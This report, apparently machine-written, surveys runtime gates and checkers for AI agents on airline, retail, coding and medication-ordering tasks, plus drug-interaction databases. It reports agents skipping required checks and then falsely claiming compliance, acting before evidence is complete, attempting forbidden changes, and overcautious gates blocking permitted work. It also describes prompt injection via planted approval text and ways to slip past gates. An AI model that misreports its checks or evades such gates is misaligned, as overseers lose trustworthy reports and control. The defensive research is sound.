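Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Evaluation of a Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Agent*, measured how often models consult a database when they don't have to. They gave four models three functions for searching 4,780 entries on herbs, symptoms, acupuncture points and other topics in traditional Asian medicine. The models then answered 1,300 multiple-choice exam questions and 600 open-ended questions about clinical cases.

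The instructions discouraged lookups by telling models to "first derive an answer from your own knowledge" and use the functions only to verify uncertain facts. Lee and colleagues added this guidance after a pilot in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the functions excessively and did worse on the clinical cases. The table shows how differently the models behaved under the same prompt. Its last two columns cover the exam questions on subjects closest to the database's contents, and the numbers of wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracies.

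| Model | Items with at least one lookup | Related exam questions answered without a lookup | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 317 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 176 | 40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 153 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 18 | 0 |

All four models were less accurate on the questions they looked up than on the rest, which suggests they tended to look up the harder ones. But GPT-5.2 got 59 questions wrong without looking anything up. Looking them up would not have corrected all of these, since the database held facts about terms, not the exam's answers.

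The lookups themselves brought modest gains. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the related questions rose by 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 8.5) across the roughly 245 questions where the scoring program could extract an answer both with and without lookups. This gain is not statistically significant after correction for the study's 16 comparisons. Without restricting the comparison to those questions, the gain seemed to be 10.2 points, from 75.4% to 85.6%, but the program could not extract an answer from 26% of the model's responses with lookups. No other model improved reliably, and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with lookups on one of the two clinical tasks.

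These were exam questions, so a skipped lookup put nobody at risk. Agents might check more often before a dangerous action, or if the prompt required it. Still, when checking is optional, the share of dangerous actions caught is the share the agent checks multiplied by the checker's own coverage. The invented checker from the first section flagged 65% of dangerous orders. If the agent consulted it for 40% of them, it would catch 26%, and at 2% it would catch about 1%. An agent that checks mainly when it is unsure may catch more than its average rate of checking implies, if the orders it is unsure about tend to be the dangerous ones.

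### Acting before checking

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using 656 synthetic cases in six fields, including healthcare, infrastructure and finance. In one group of 131 cases, the agent should gather specific facts and then take exactly one action. For example, before refunding a charge, it should confirm that the charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. A program checks the record of tool calls to see whether each fact came from the right source before the action.

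Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs the agent). In 37% to 67% of the cases where the agent attempted an action, it did so before the required evidence was complete. The rate was 39% or 43% for Claude Opus 5, depending on the harness, and 46% or 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten configurations chose the right action at least 93% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much worse at finding out the facts before acting than at judging whether a proposed action should be allowed, blocked or deferred, which they got right in at least 94% of cases.

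The agents could not see the list of required facts, so some of these failures may reflect a stricter standard than a reasonable person would apply. An action taken without full evidence can also be correct. The skipped steps were lookups of ordinary records, which are closely related to hazard checks but not identical to them.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash acted less often as a result but still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 episodes with an action, the agent called the affected tool at some point, though not necessarily before acting. A system warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three models. Developers who rely on a similar prompt sentence to make agents respect a no-match result should probably test it first.

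Agents also misreport their own checks. In some runs of *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long standing document, the agent skipped a required check and continued as if it had passed. In others, the agent did the check and then acted against the result. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. Operators therefore need a log of the checks, because the agent's final report is poor evidence that they happened.

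### Gates in a simulated airline

Much of the evidence on gates comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), a test of customer-service agents developed from the earlier *τ-bench* (2024). A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The airline version suits research on gates because its policy includes two warnings that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules.

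The silent failures described at the start of this report came from this airline. Reddy and colleagues tried to prevent them with four gates, each a short program that reads the proposed call and the current database. The gates can't change data, don't call a model and don't have access to the benchmark's answers. They run in order, and the first rejection stops the call. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, which avoids false alarms from faulty code. For a severe hazard, blocking the call after a crash seems safer, because otherwise the crash removes the protection without anyone noticing.

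In their audit of the gates, Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoided the rejected call. The last column gives the change in success rate when they removed that gate from a set of five, which included one extra candidate.

| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct | Effect of removal on success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that break the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown | 161 | 161 | −2 |
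| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage | Updates that misprice free bags or remove bags against policy | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Passenger count | Any change in the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 |

With the four gates in place, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, five for each of the 50 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 21 percentage points. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as its estimated chance of succeeding at a task five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%.

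The gains came mostly from the 26 tasks with at least one gate rejection, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 points, which could be chance. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Configurations with the gates succeeded in all 16 runs, and those without them succeeded in at most one of 16. The cancellation gate reads the booking record, so the customer's false information did not affect its result.

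Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain. That fits the gate's perfect record but is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing it reduced the gain by only 2 points. Differences of a few points may be noise, so the ranking of the gates is less certain than the overall effect. The suite that produced the gain also included a baggage gate that was almost always wrong.

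The replication used new seeds but the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the gates while consulting the same policy. They also did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. In a smaller experiment with the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points, and nobody has replicated the result. The gates rejected calls in 43 of that model's 250 runs, so a more capable model still attempted forbidden changes.

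Gates did not improve success on eight retail tasks from τ²-bench, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Success went from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them, a difference within the noise. Much of the drop came from a bug in the retail gates that blocked corrected calls the tools would have accepted. A team should therefore check which rules its tools already enforce before building gates for them.

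### Where a gate's facts come from

A gate that depends on the agent to report whether the customer has consented is only as reliable as the agent. The same problem arises when a second language model does the checking. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model that reads the conversation approves or rejects each call. It approved one call because the agent claimed that a $200 gift card covered a fare difference of $192. Only the booking system prevented a wrong booking, by rejecting the payment for insufficient balance.

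*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, avoids this by having its gate keep a store of facts filled only from fields in real tool results and from the user's own messages. Nothing the agent writes enters the store. If an attacker plants the sentence "the user has approved this transfer" in an invoice and the agent repeats it, the store still has no approval from the user, so the transfer stays blocked.

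The gate also accepts each confirmation for only one attempt. If an approved payment fails and the agent tries again, it needs a new approval, because the second call may differ from the one the user saw. When a fact is missing, a rule that requires a condition blocks the call, but a rule that forbids a condition lets it through. If a medication list fails to load, for example, "block unless the record shows no statin" is safer than "block if the record shows a statin".

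User messages and tool results are reliable for different facts. Only the customer can consent to a charge, but the customer in the deceptive airline task was wrong about the booking. Some facts exist only in the conversation. For example, the airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) take the reason for a cancellation from the customer's words. Zhou and Zhang apply a similar distinction to documents. A company directory can identify the partner an agent may send a report to, but a document that asks the agent to copy in a second person does not give it permission to do so.

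Even a medication list fetched from the health record can be out of date. If the patient on simvastatin stopped taking it last month and tells the agent so, the gate will still wrongly block the order. Letting the agent's summary of her remark lift the block would make the check depend on the agent's account again. Having a clinician confirm the remark and update the record is safer, and the gate will then pass the order.

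A checker can misinterpret a user's message. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, PolicyGuard rejected a valid change because the customer confirmed it in a full sentence instead of with the single word "yes". A confirmation button that records consent as a data field would avoid this.

Some of the facts needed to check an action never reach the agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a staffing document that HR had temporarily placed in a shared folder. Only HR and management were allowed to see it, but the agent could not learn this from the file or the folder. A gate can prevent such a leak only if it has its own access to the document's permissions.

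### Requiring an earlier event

A gate can also make a consulted checker compulsory by refusing an action until the check has happened. The airline's read-before-write gate is a simple version. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, built a more general one for coding agents. Of the 64 software projects they studied, 81% had instruction files with rules about the order of events or the flow of data. The standard example is to run the tests before committing a change (saving it to the project's history).

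A gate that only asks whether the tests have ever run would be easy to satisfy by accident. ActPlane's rule allows a commit only if

t(last successful test run) > t(last change to a source file)

where t is the time of the event. If the agent tests at 10:00 and edits a file at 10:05, a commit at 10:10 breaks the rule until the tests run again. A test run that crashes or fails does not count. To evaluate the rule, ActPlane has to keep a record of events throughout the session.

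The same pattern would work for prescriptions. An order could go through only if an interaction check had come back clear since the last change to the order or the medication list. The record of each check would have to include the patient and drugs it covered. Otherwise the agent could pass the gate by checking a different order, much as an agent in Lin and colleagues' cases might look up one charge and refund another.

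In ActPlane, a "block" rule denies an operation before it happens, a "kill" rule terminates the program afterwards, and a "notify" rule just sends the agent a message. Only a "block" rule would act early enough to stop a payment.

ActPlane enforces its rules in the operating system's kernel, below the agent's tools. A gate on tool calls checks the command that starts a script but may miss a commit that the script makes. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 38 rules and 190 recorded coding sessions, 114 of which contained a violation. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three systems that work on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The gap was widest when the violation was inside a script or a file that looked harmless. But a custom program that made commits without Git would still evade a rule that matches Git's name.

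### After a refusal

An agent can still fail its task after a checker blocks an action. In one of the airline tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five runs. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports the same difficulty in another set of tests, where checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes but the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative.

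Agents comply much more often when a refusal comes with an explanation. Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane with and without messages such as an instruction to run the tests first. The agent went on to comply after 86 of 88 detected violations (97.7%) with the messages, and after 27 of 86 (31.4%) with a bare denial. A language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers reviewed a sample by hand. Reddy and colleagues did not run this comparison, so part of their gain may come from the reasons their gates returned.

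Explanations can also do harm when the checker is wrong. Of the 76 sessions without a violation, ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 when it gave reasons and with one when it did not. Zheng and colleagues trace 17 of the 18 to overly broad rules. An agent that follows explanations well will probably follow mistaken ones too, so when a gate like the airline's baggage gate is wrong, a clear message could do more damage than a vague one.

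## How do written safety rules become checks a computer can run?

Most safety rules start as prose in a hospital protocol, a laboratory manual or a company policy. A gate can enforce a rule only after someone has turned it into a condition a program can test. Reddy and colleagues did this by hand for their simulated airline, and their baggage gate was almost always wrong. Several research groups now have a language model do the translation. Yu and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong in this translation. Their system, NOMOS, calls a model only to prepare the rules, before the agent starts work.

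### One sentence, from clause to rule

The airline policy in τ²-bench contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS splits the policy into clauses with ordinary code and gives each one to Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own computers. The model completes a statement of the form "block these tools when this condition holds" rather than writing code, and it has to pick the condition from a fixed list.

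For this policy sentence, the model picks the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool that changes a reservation's flights. The resulting candidate rule contains an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, the condition and the original sentence, so an auditor can trace any refusal back to the policy.

There are two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition is true, as here. A "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition becomes true, for example until the customer has confirmed. NOMOS looks up the condition in a table to determine the rule's type. In an earlier version that gave the model more freedom, some rules came out reversed and blocked the permitted case.

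Static checks then compare names in the candidate rule with names in the tools' specifications. The condition must be on the list and the tool must exist. The condition needs a reservation number, so the tool must accept one. The rule must not block a tool that the agent needs to satisfy it, and no other rule may place the opposite requirement on the same tool. The basic-economy candidate passes all these checks.

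Because the model's answers vary between runs, NOMOS extracts rules from the policy five times and keeps only those that appear in a majority of runs. The basic-economy rule met this threshold and became one of ten enforced airline rules. When an agent tries to change a reservation's flights, the gate looks up the cabin class and blocks the call if the class is basic economy.

For each of the 34 conditions in the three τ²-bench domains, a person still has to write the code that evaluates it and record which arguments it reads and which tools can satisfy it. This approach probably does not save labour for a single policy, since Yu and colleagues needed only 16 hand-written rules for the airline and 11 for the retailer as a comparison set. It would save labour when a policy changes or a second policy reuses the same conditions. A pharmacy would need its own conditions, such as "the patient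 takes a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor". LabGuard's rules for chemicals also depend on conditions that someone has programmed.

### Errors in translation

From the five runs, NOMOS collected 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. The static checks found structural defects in 29 of the airline rules (37%) and 7 of the retailer rules (13%). These rules named real tools but could not work as written.

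| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule guards every tool, and the checks cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| A confirmation rule also guards harmless lookups | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

NOMOS repaired some of these candidates and rejected others, ending up with ten airline rules and five retail rules. Most of the reduction came from removing duplicates (42 airline and 45 retail) rather than defective candidates, because the five runs kept producing the same rules.

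The most damaging defect came from a reasonable instruction in the retail policy, which tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their user ID. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. With that rule in force, no retail conversation could proceed. The static check removed the two lookup tools from the rule and left the rest intact.

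A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model extract the airline rules, one rule required authentication before any of the 14 tools could be used. The airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call. The researchers also drew a new set of candidate rules and turned off every static check. As a result, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the retailer's 5 could not function. Even with the checks on, each rule is tested for deadlock individually, so two rules that each block what the other needs will both pass.

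Some defective rules never block anything. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data agents read. One condition tested whether the user had named a message's recipient by reading an argument called `recipient`, but in the office-work part of the benchmark, the email tool's argument is called `recipients`. Because the argument was missing, the condition counted as false and the rule never fired, though an operator who saw the rule in the file would have had no reason to suspect it. Five of that rule set's six pairings of a condition with a tool were inactive in this way, and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.3% with no gate.

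Other rules run but have the wrong meaning. In a trial on a telecom policy, one clause said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The same condition was correct for a tool that resumes suspended phone lines, because an overdue bill is a good reason to refuse. No static check can distinguish the two cases, since the names match in both.

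Yu and colleagues caught the telecom error by replaying the rules over recordings of an agent that had worked without a gate. In the runs where the agent completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests but none of the 44 calls to the phone-line tool. Their method flags a rule for a given tool if it would have refused at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful runs. The method requires recordings of an agent doing the job, and it misses rules that are wrong less often.

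Yu and colleagues also cite a measurement of generated rules from AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026), a language in which developers write rules for agents. Rules that a model wrote for embodied agents, such as household robots, had a precision of 95.56% and a recall, or coverage, of 70.96%. About 4% of their flags were false alarms, and they missed about 29% of what they should have caught.

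### Violations and completed tasks

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of the finished rules by running an agent built on the same Gemma model with and without the gate, on 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. They counted violations with their separate hand-written rules, because scoring the gate with its own rules would be circular.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
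|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a scored rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In the airline domain, the violation rate fell partly because the agent did much less. It executed a third as many state-changing calls, and the gate refused 226 attempts. A gate should cause most of this reduction, since two-thirds of the original calls had broken a rule. The agent also completed slightly more tasks on average. That gain could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +18.0 points), but the gain in completing a task two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. In retail, the agent was almost as active as before, and the small drop in completed tasks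 could also be chance.

The size of the fall also depends on how one reads a sentence in both policies, which requires the agent to list the details of an action and get the customer's "yes" before changing the database. Yu and colleagues read this as one "yes" per change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline's rate without a gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and the retailer's is 13.6% instead of 30.8%. The gate still helps under this reading, but the retailer's gain in tasks completed without a violation nearly disappears.

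These rates cover only the clauses that the researchers managed to encode. The compiler extracted candidates from 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retailer's 12. Yu and colleagues also checked the scoring rules by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls, and found two retail clauses that the rules had handled badly, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Adding two scoring rules for these clauses raised the retail violation rate under the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the gate had no rule for either. Claude also flagged 14 calls under clauses that the scoring rules did not cover, but it was often wrong, so that number is only a rough indication of how much remains unscored.

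The gate reduced task completion much more on some AgentDojo tasks. The benchmark has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of rules for each of its four parts. These rules mostly allow the agent to act only on people, accounts and links that the user has named. Without attacks, the gate reduced task completion from 90.5% to 14.3% on Slack tasks and from 87.5% to 65.0% on office tasks. Completion fell by 8.3 points on banking tasks and 5.0 points on travel tasks, which could be chance. The gate cut the success rate of attacks on Slack tasks from 70.5% to zero.

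Slack is worst affected because its ordinary tasks involve acting on things the agent finds by reading. If a user asks for a summary of an article a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link the user never mentioned, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. A rule of this kind could cause the same problem for a hospital agent that follows up on laboratory results.

All of this evidence comes from one company's preprint. The company published every enforced rule and the hand-written rules used for scoring, so outsiders can check the translations. They can't rerun them because the company has not released its compiler or gate.

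### Other ways to make the translation

Other groups translate policies into different forms and check different things before relying on the translations. Some use Cedar, a language for access-control policies, or Datalog, a language for querying databases with logical rules. Others use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, or Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

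| Form of the rules | What decides each call | What the builders check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | Fixed code | Whatever the programmer chooses to test |
| Conditions from a fixed list (NOMOS) | Fixed code | Each rule can function |
| Generated code with tests | Fixed code | The code passes generated examples |
| Cedar policies | Cedar's policy engine | No policy is empty or conflicts with another |
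| SMT constraints | A solver | A person guides the translation |
| Datalog rules | A Datalog engine | Every requirement has a rule, and every rule has a source |
| Generated code with a proof | Fixed code, after a model supplies its inputs | The code meets generated constraints |
| Lean rules | Compiled Lean code | The program applies the rules as logic defines them |
| A checklist | A language model | Little, since the model interprets the policy at each call |

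Hand-written rules don't depend on a model's reading of the policy, but people misread policies too. On the airline tasks, the agent completed 47.6% of tasks with NOMOS's rules, 46.4% with the frontier model's rules and 42.8% with the 16 rules the researchers wrote by hand. Only the difference between NOMOS's rules and the hand-written ones was statistically significant, and only just. Automatic translation was therefore competitive on this short policy, though it started from a list of conditions that people had already written.

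ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), has a model write a Python guard for each tool. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the system also generates examples of compliant and forbidden calls, and rewrites the guard until it passes tests based on those examples. If the system misunderstands a rule in the same way when writing both the guard and the examples, the tests will not catch the error.

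ToolGuard's guards also don't have access to the conversation, so they can't check whether the customer has agreed to a booking. *PolicyGuard* compared this approach with its own model, which receives the conversation, the policy and a generated checklist. The table gives the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts.

| Agent's model | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
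|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of state-changing calls, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. Of the 26 tasks that required a change to the database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 every time without ToolGuard and 5 with it. PolicyGuard's developers ran this comparison. The gains for individual models are small, and some could be due to chance.

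Reducing a policy to a checklist also loses information. PolicyGuard tested a version that removed the policy text, kept only the checklist and blocked any call with an unmet item. The share of calls blocked rose from 44% to 60%, and success on tasks that required a change fell by 15 points. With the full policy, the model could recognise that some items did not apply.

Using a model to check rules takes longer and is less consistent. Yu and colleagues built their own version of such a checker, which completed about as many airline tasks as NOMOS but took 74% longer per conversation and made 347 model calls over 250 runs. NOMOS made no model calls and decided each tool call in microseconds. A model can also be persuaded. On 24 tasks where PolicyGuard should have refused the customer's request, it succeeded in all four attempts on every task. When the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor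 had approved the request, it did so on only 87.5% of tasks, compared with 75% for an agent with no checker.

Cedar and SMT solvers offer stronger analysis of the rules themselves. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model draft Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, then used Cedar's analyser to find policies that had no effect or contradicted each other. Winston, Winston and Just (2026) had a model translate tool-use policies into constraints under a person's guidance, then ran an SMT solver on every tool call. According to PolicyGuard's review of the field, these constraints cover only the call's arguments.

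Datalog can also express how one event influenced another. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which messages and tool results came before each action. To stop confidential data from leaking through an agent that has read a malicious document, a developer can write:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The gate denies an action if it sends something outside the organisation, carries sensitive data and is "tainted", meaning that untrusted input has influenced it. Under further rules, taint passes from one step to the next, so an email is tainted if it depends on a message that depends on an untrusted document. The engine always reaches a decision, usually in under a millisecond.

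With FORGE, three frontier models' average completion rate on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. On AgentDojo, one FORGE policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but task completion without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The rules can also be cruder than the logic around them. PolicyGuard reports that an earlier published version of the airline policy searched for keywords to recognise what a customer had said, which fails when the customer phrases it differently.

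FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the Datalog policy denies it, provided that every relevant action passes through the gate and the gate receives accurate facts. The guarantee does not cover the translation from English into Datalog, which can omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. FORGE's developers therefore check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it.

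### What a proof about a rule covers

Two systems also prove properties of the checker. One is *VeriGuard* (2025), in which a model writes a policy function in code and, separately, formal constraints. The system then tests and verifies the code, revising it until it meets the constraints. The code and constraints come from the same request and agent description, so the same misreading could affect both and the proof would still succeed.

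Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, used a model to draft 45 rules from the τ²-bench policies and then corrected them by hand. Their rules are of three kinds. A permit allows a class of actions, a requirement adds an obligation, and a forbid rules an action out. The gate allows a call exactly when

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule fails to evaluate)

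where ∧ means "and". The last condition stops a missing or malformed fact from counting as permission. Sankar and colleagues proved that their program follows this definition for every possible history of events, including rules about time, such as "the agent has read this order since it last changed". Lean checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, so they add no delay to each call.

In tests with five Qwen models, agents without the gate executed at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid. Agents with the gate executed none, as expected from the proof. A language model also judged the agents' behaviour against the original English policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with a gate that gave reasons for its refusals. Sankar and colleagues examined the 88 cases still flagged with the gate and found that some were the judge's mistakes. Others involved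 requirements missing from the Lean rules or incorrect records of what the customer had confirmed. Two of the Lean rules were also stricter than the English policy.

The theorem relates a program to a set of rules written in logic, not to the English policy. Sankar and colleagues state that their proofs do not catch errors in formalising the policy, so a person still has to check that each formula means the same as the English sentence it represents.

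One such error survived in NOMOS's basic-economy rule. The policy forbids changing a basic-economy passenger's flights but lets the passenger upgrade to a better cabin on the same flights. The airline uses one tool for both kinds of change, and NOMOS's rule blocks both. Yu and colleagues examined 15 of the rule's refusals. All 15 were attempts to change only the cabin, and the policy allowed at least four of them.

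Their other safeguards did not catch this error. The static checks passed because every name matched. The replay over old recordings raised no flag because the refusal rate for that tool stayed below 90%. The hand-written scoring rules contained the same mistake, so they matched all 228 of the compiled airline rules' refusals on the recorded calls. The researchers found the error only by looking at individual refused calls alongside the surrounding conversations. Even a correct proof that the gate blocks every flight change in basic economy would not have revealed that the rule was wrong.

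Some written rules have no single correct translation into a check. For example, the policy's author has to decide whether one "yes" covers one change or several, and no proof can settle it. Vague legal terms are even harder to encode.

A medical checker can have the same gap. If a programmer proved that a checker always enforces the short list of contraindications on simvastatin's label, the checker would be certain to block harmless orders for azithromycin.

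## How many dangerous prescriptions do drug-interaction databases catch?

Most hospitals buy a commercial drug-interaction database instead of writing their own rules from drug labels. The database's editors compile its entries from the medical literature, and the hospital connects it to the software doctors use to order medicines. AI agents are starting to query the same databases, so hospitals' experience is the best guide to how many dangerous prescriptions an agent's checker would catch.

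### What an entry holds

Merative owns Micromedex, one of the large commercial databases. Its *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* (2023) lists the fields of an entry: severity, speed of onset, quality of the evidence, probable mechanism, effect on the patient, recommended management and supporting literature. For simvastatin and clarithromycin, the mechanism would be inhibition of CYP3A4, the effect would be muscle damage, and the recommended management would be to pause the statin or use a different drug.

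Drug-interaction databases rate severity and evidence in separate fields. *Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes* (Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues, 2025) describes a severity scale that runs from minor through moderate and major (potentially life-threatening) to contraindicated, meaning patients should not take the drugs together. Evidence is "excellent" if controlled studies support the interaction, and "fair" if documentation is limited but pharmacology makes the interaction likely. A severe interaction can have only fair evidence, so an agent that reads just the severity field can't distinguish it from one that controlled studies have confirmed.

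Some fields in drug-interaction databases are often empty. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) reports that Wolters Kluwer's Lexidrug, formerly Lexicomp, gave the time of onset for 193 of 280 clinically important drug pairs and an alternative drug for 150. For nearly half of the pairs, an agent would learn that its order was dangerous but would have to find a substitute elsewhere.

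Merative also has rules for which interactions its editors include. They accept an interaction if, for example, a human study with at least six subjects supports it, or if case reports score high enough on a standard scale of probability. They leave out interactions known only from animal or test-tube studies, interactions that occur only outside normal doses, and drug pairs that researchers tested and found harmless. A no-match result from Micromedex can therefore also mean that its editors found the evidence too weak.

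### From a drug's name to its entry

RxNorm, a catalogue of codes for drug names, has one code for the ingredient simvastatin and others for products that contain it, such as a 40 mg tablet. To check an order for "Zocor 40 mg", software matches the text to a product code, finds the ingredient's code, and looks that up in the interaction database.

The US National Library of Medicine, which maintains RxNorm, offers this conversion as a free web service. *RxNorm API* gives an example in which the service finds the RxNorm code from the code on a drug's package. The wrong generic names in *RxScribe Bench* suggest that package codes are safer than names an agent supplies from memory. When a name has no match or several, the checker should stop the order and ask, because otherwise the drug goes unchecked without any warning.

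Databases also need lists of the drugs in each class. The Library's RxClass service supplies classes and their members, while Merative uses its own criteria to decide which drugs count as inhibitors of each enzyme.

### Simulated dangerous orders

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of how well record systems in working hospitals catch dangerous prescriptions. The test is run by the Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of healthcare. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its own record system, with their diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician orders medicines for them and records whether the system warns, blocks the order or does nothing. Experts took nearly all of the dangerous orders from real cases in which patients were hurt or died. The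 test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them.

A hospital's score is the percentage of the test's dangerous orders that its system catches. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, hospitals averaged 85.6% on basic checks, such as those for allergies and drug pairs, but 46.1% on advanced checks, most of which need more facts about the patient, such as a diagnosis or a lab result.

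These figures reflect both the quality of the database and how each hospital set it up. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, separated the two for Medi-Span, another Wolters Kluwer database. They ran one version of the 2018 test on Medi-Span with every alert switched on, and compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used Medi-Span that year.

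| Dangerous order | Medi-Span, all alerts on | Average hospital using Medi-Span |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route, such as an injection into the spine | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interacting pair of drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
| Two drugs that do the same job | 100% | 75.0% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
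| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |
| Orders that could kill | 100% | 81.2% |

The database had a rule for almost every danger in the test, but the average hospital caught only about two-thirds of them. Hospitals can set a minimum severity for interaction alerts, raise the threshold for dose warnings or reclassify individual drug pairs. The choice of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals. In the 2024 test, 16 hospitals in one organisation that used the same record system and database had scores ranging from 26% to 89%.

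Some of the gap comes from missing patient information. Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but only if the patient's record shows that she is pregnant, and most hospitals have trouble keeping that entry accurate. An AI agent that queried Medi-Span with a record that omitted the pregnancy would miss the danger too.

The 94% also needs some caution because two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer and the score comes from a single version of the test. Co and colleagues left out two categories, orders that conflict with a laboratory result and drugs that need follow-up tests, because the company could not test them. Hospitals do badly on both. In *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023), 112 hospitals averaged 52.4% on the first and 32.6% on the second. A product that displays all possible alerts should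 also do well on a test of dangerous orders, and the comparison did not measure how many false alarms Medi-Span raises with every alert on.

Hospitals did better than the database on the wrong-route orders partly because many had removed the dangerous option from the order form. For example, the cancer drug vincristine is deadly if injected into the spine, so some hospitals' systems allow only intravenous orders for it. A developer could do the same for an agent by limiting its ordering tool to a fixed list of routes for each drug, so that the agent can't write the dangerous order.

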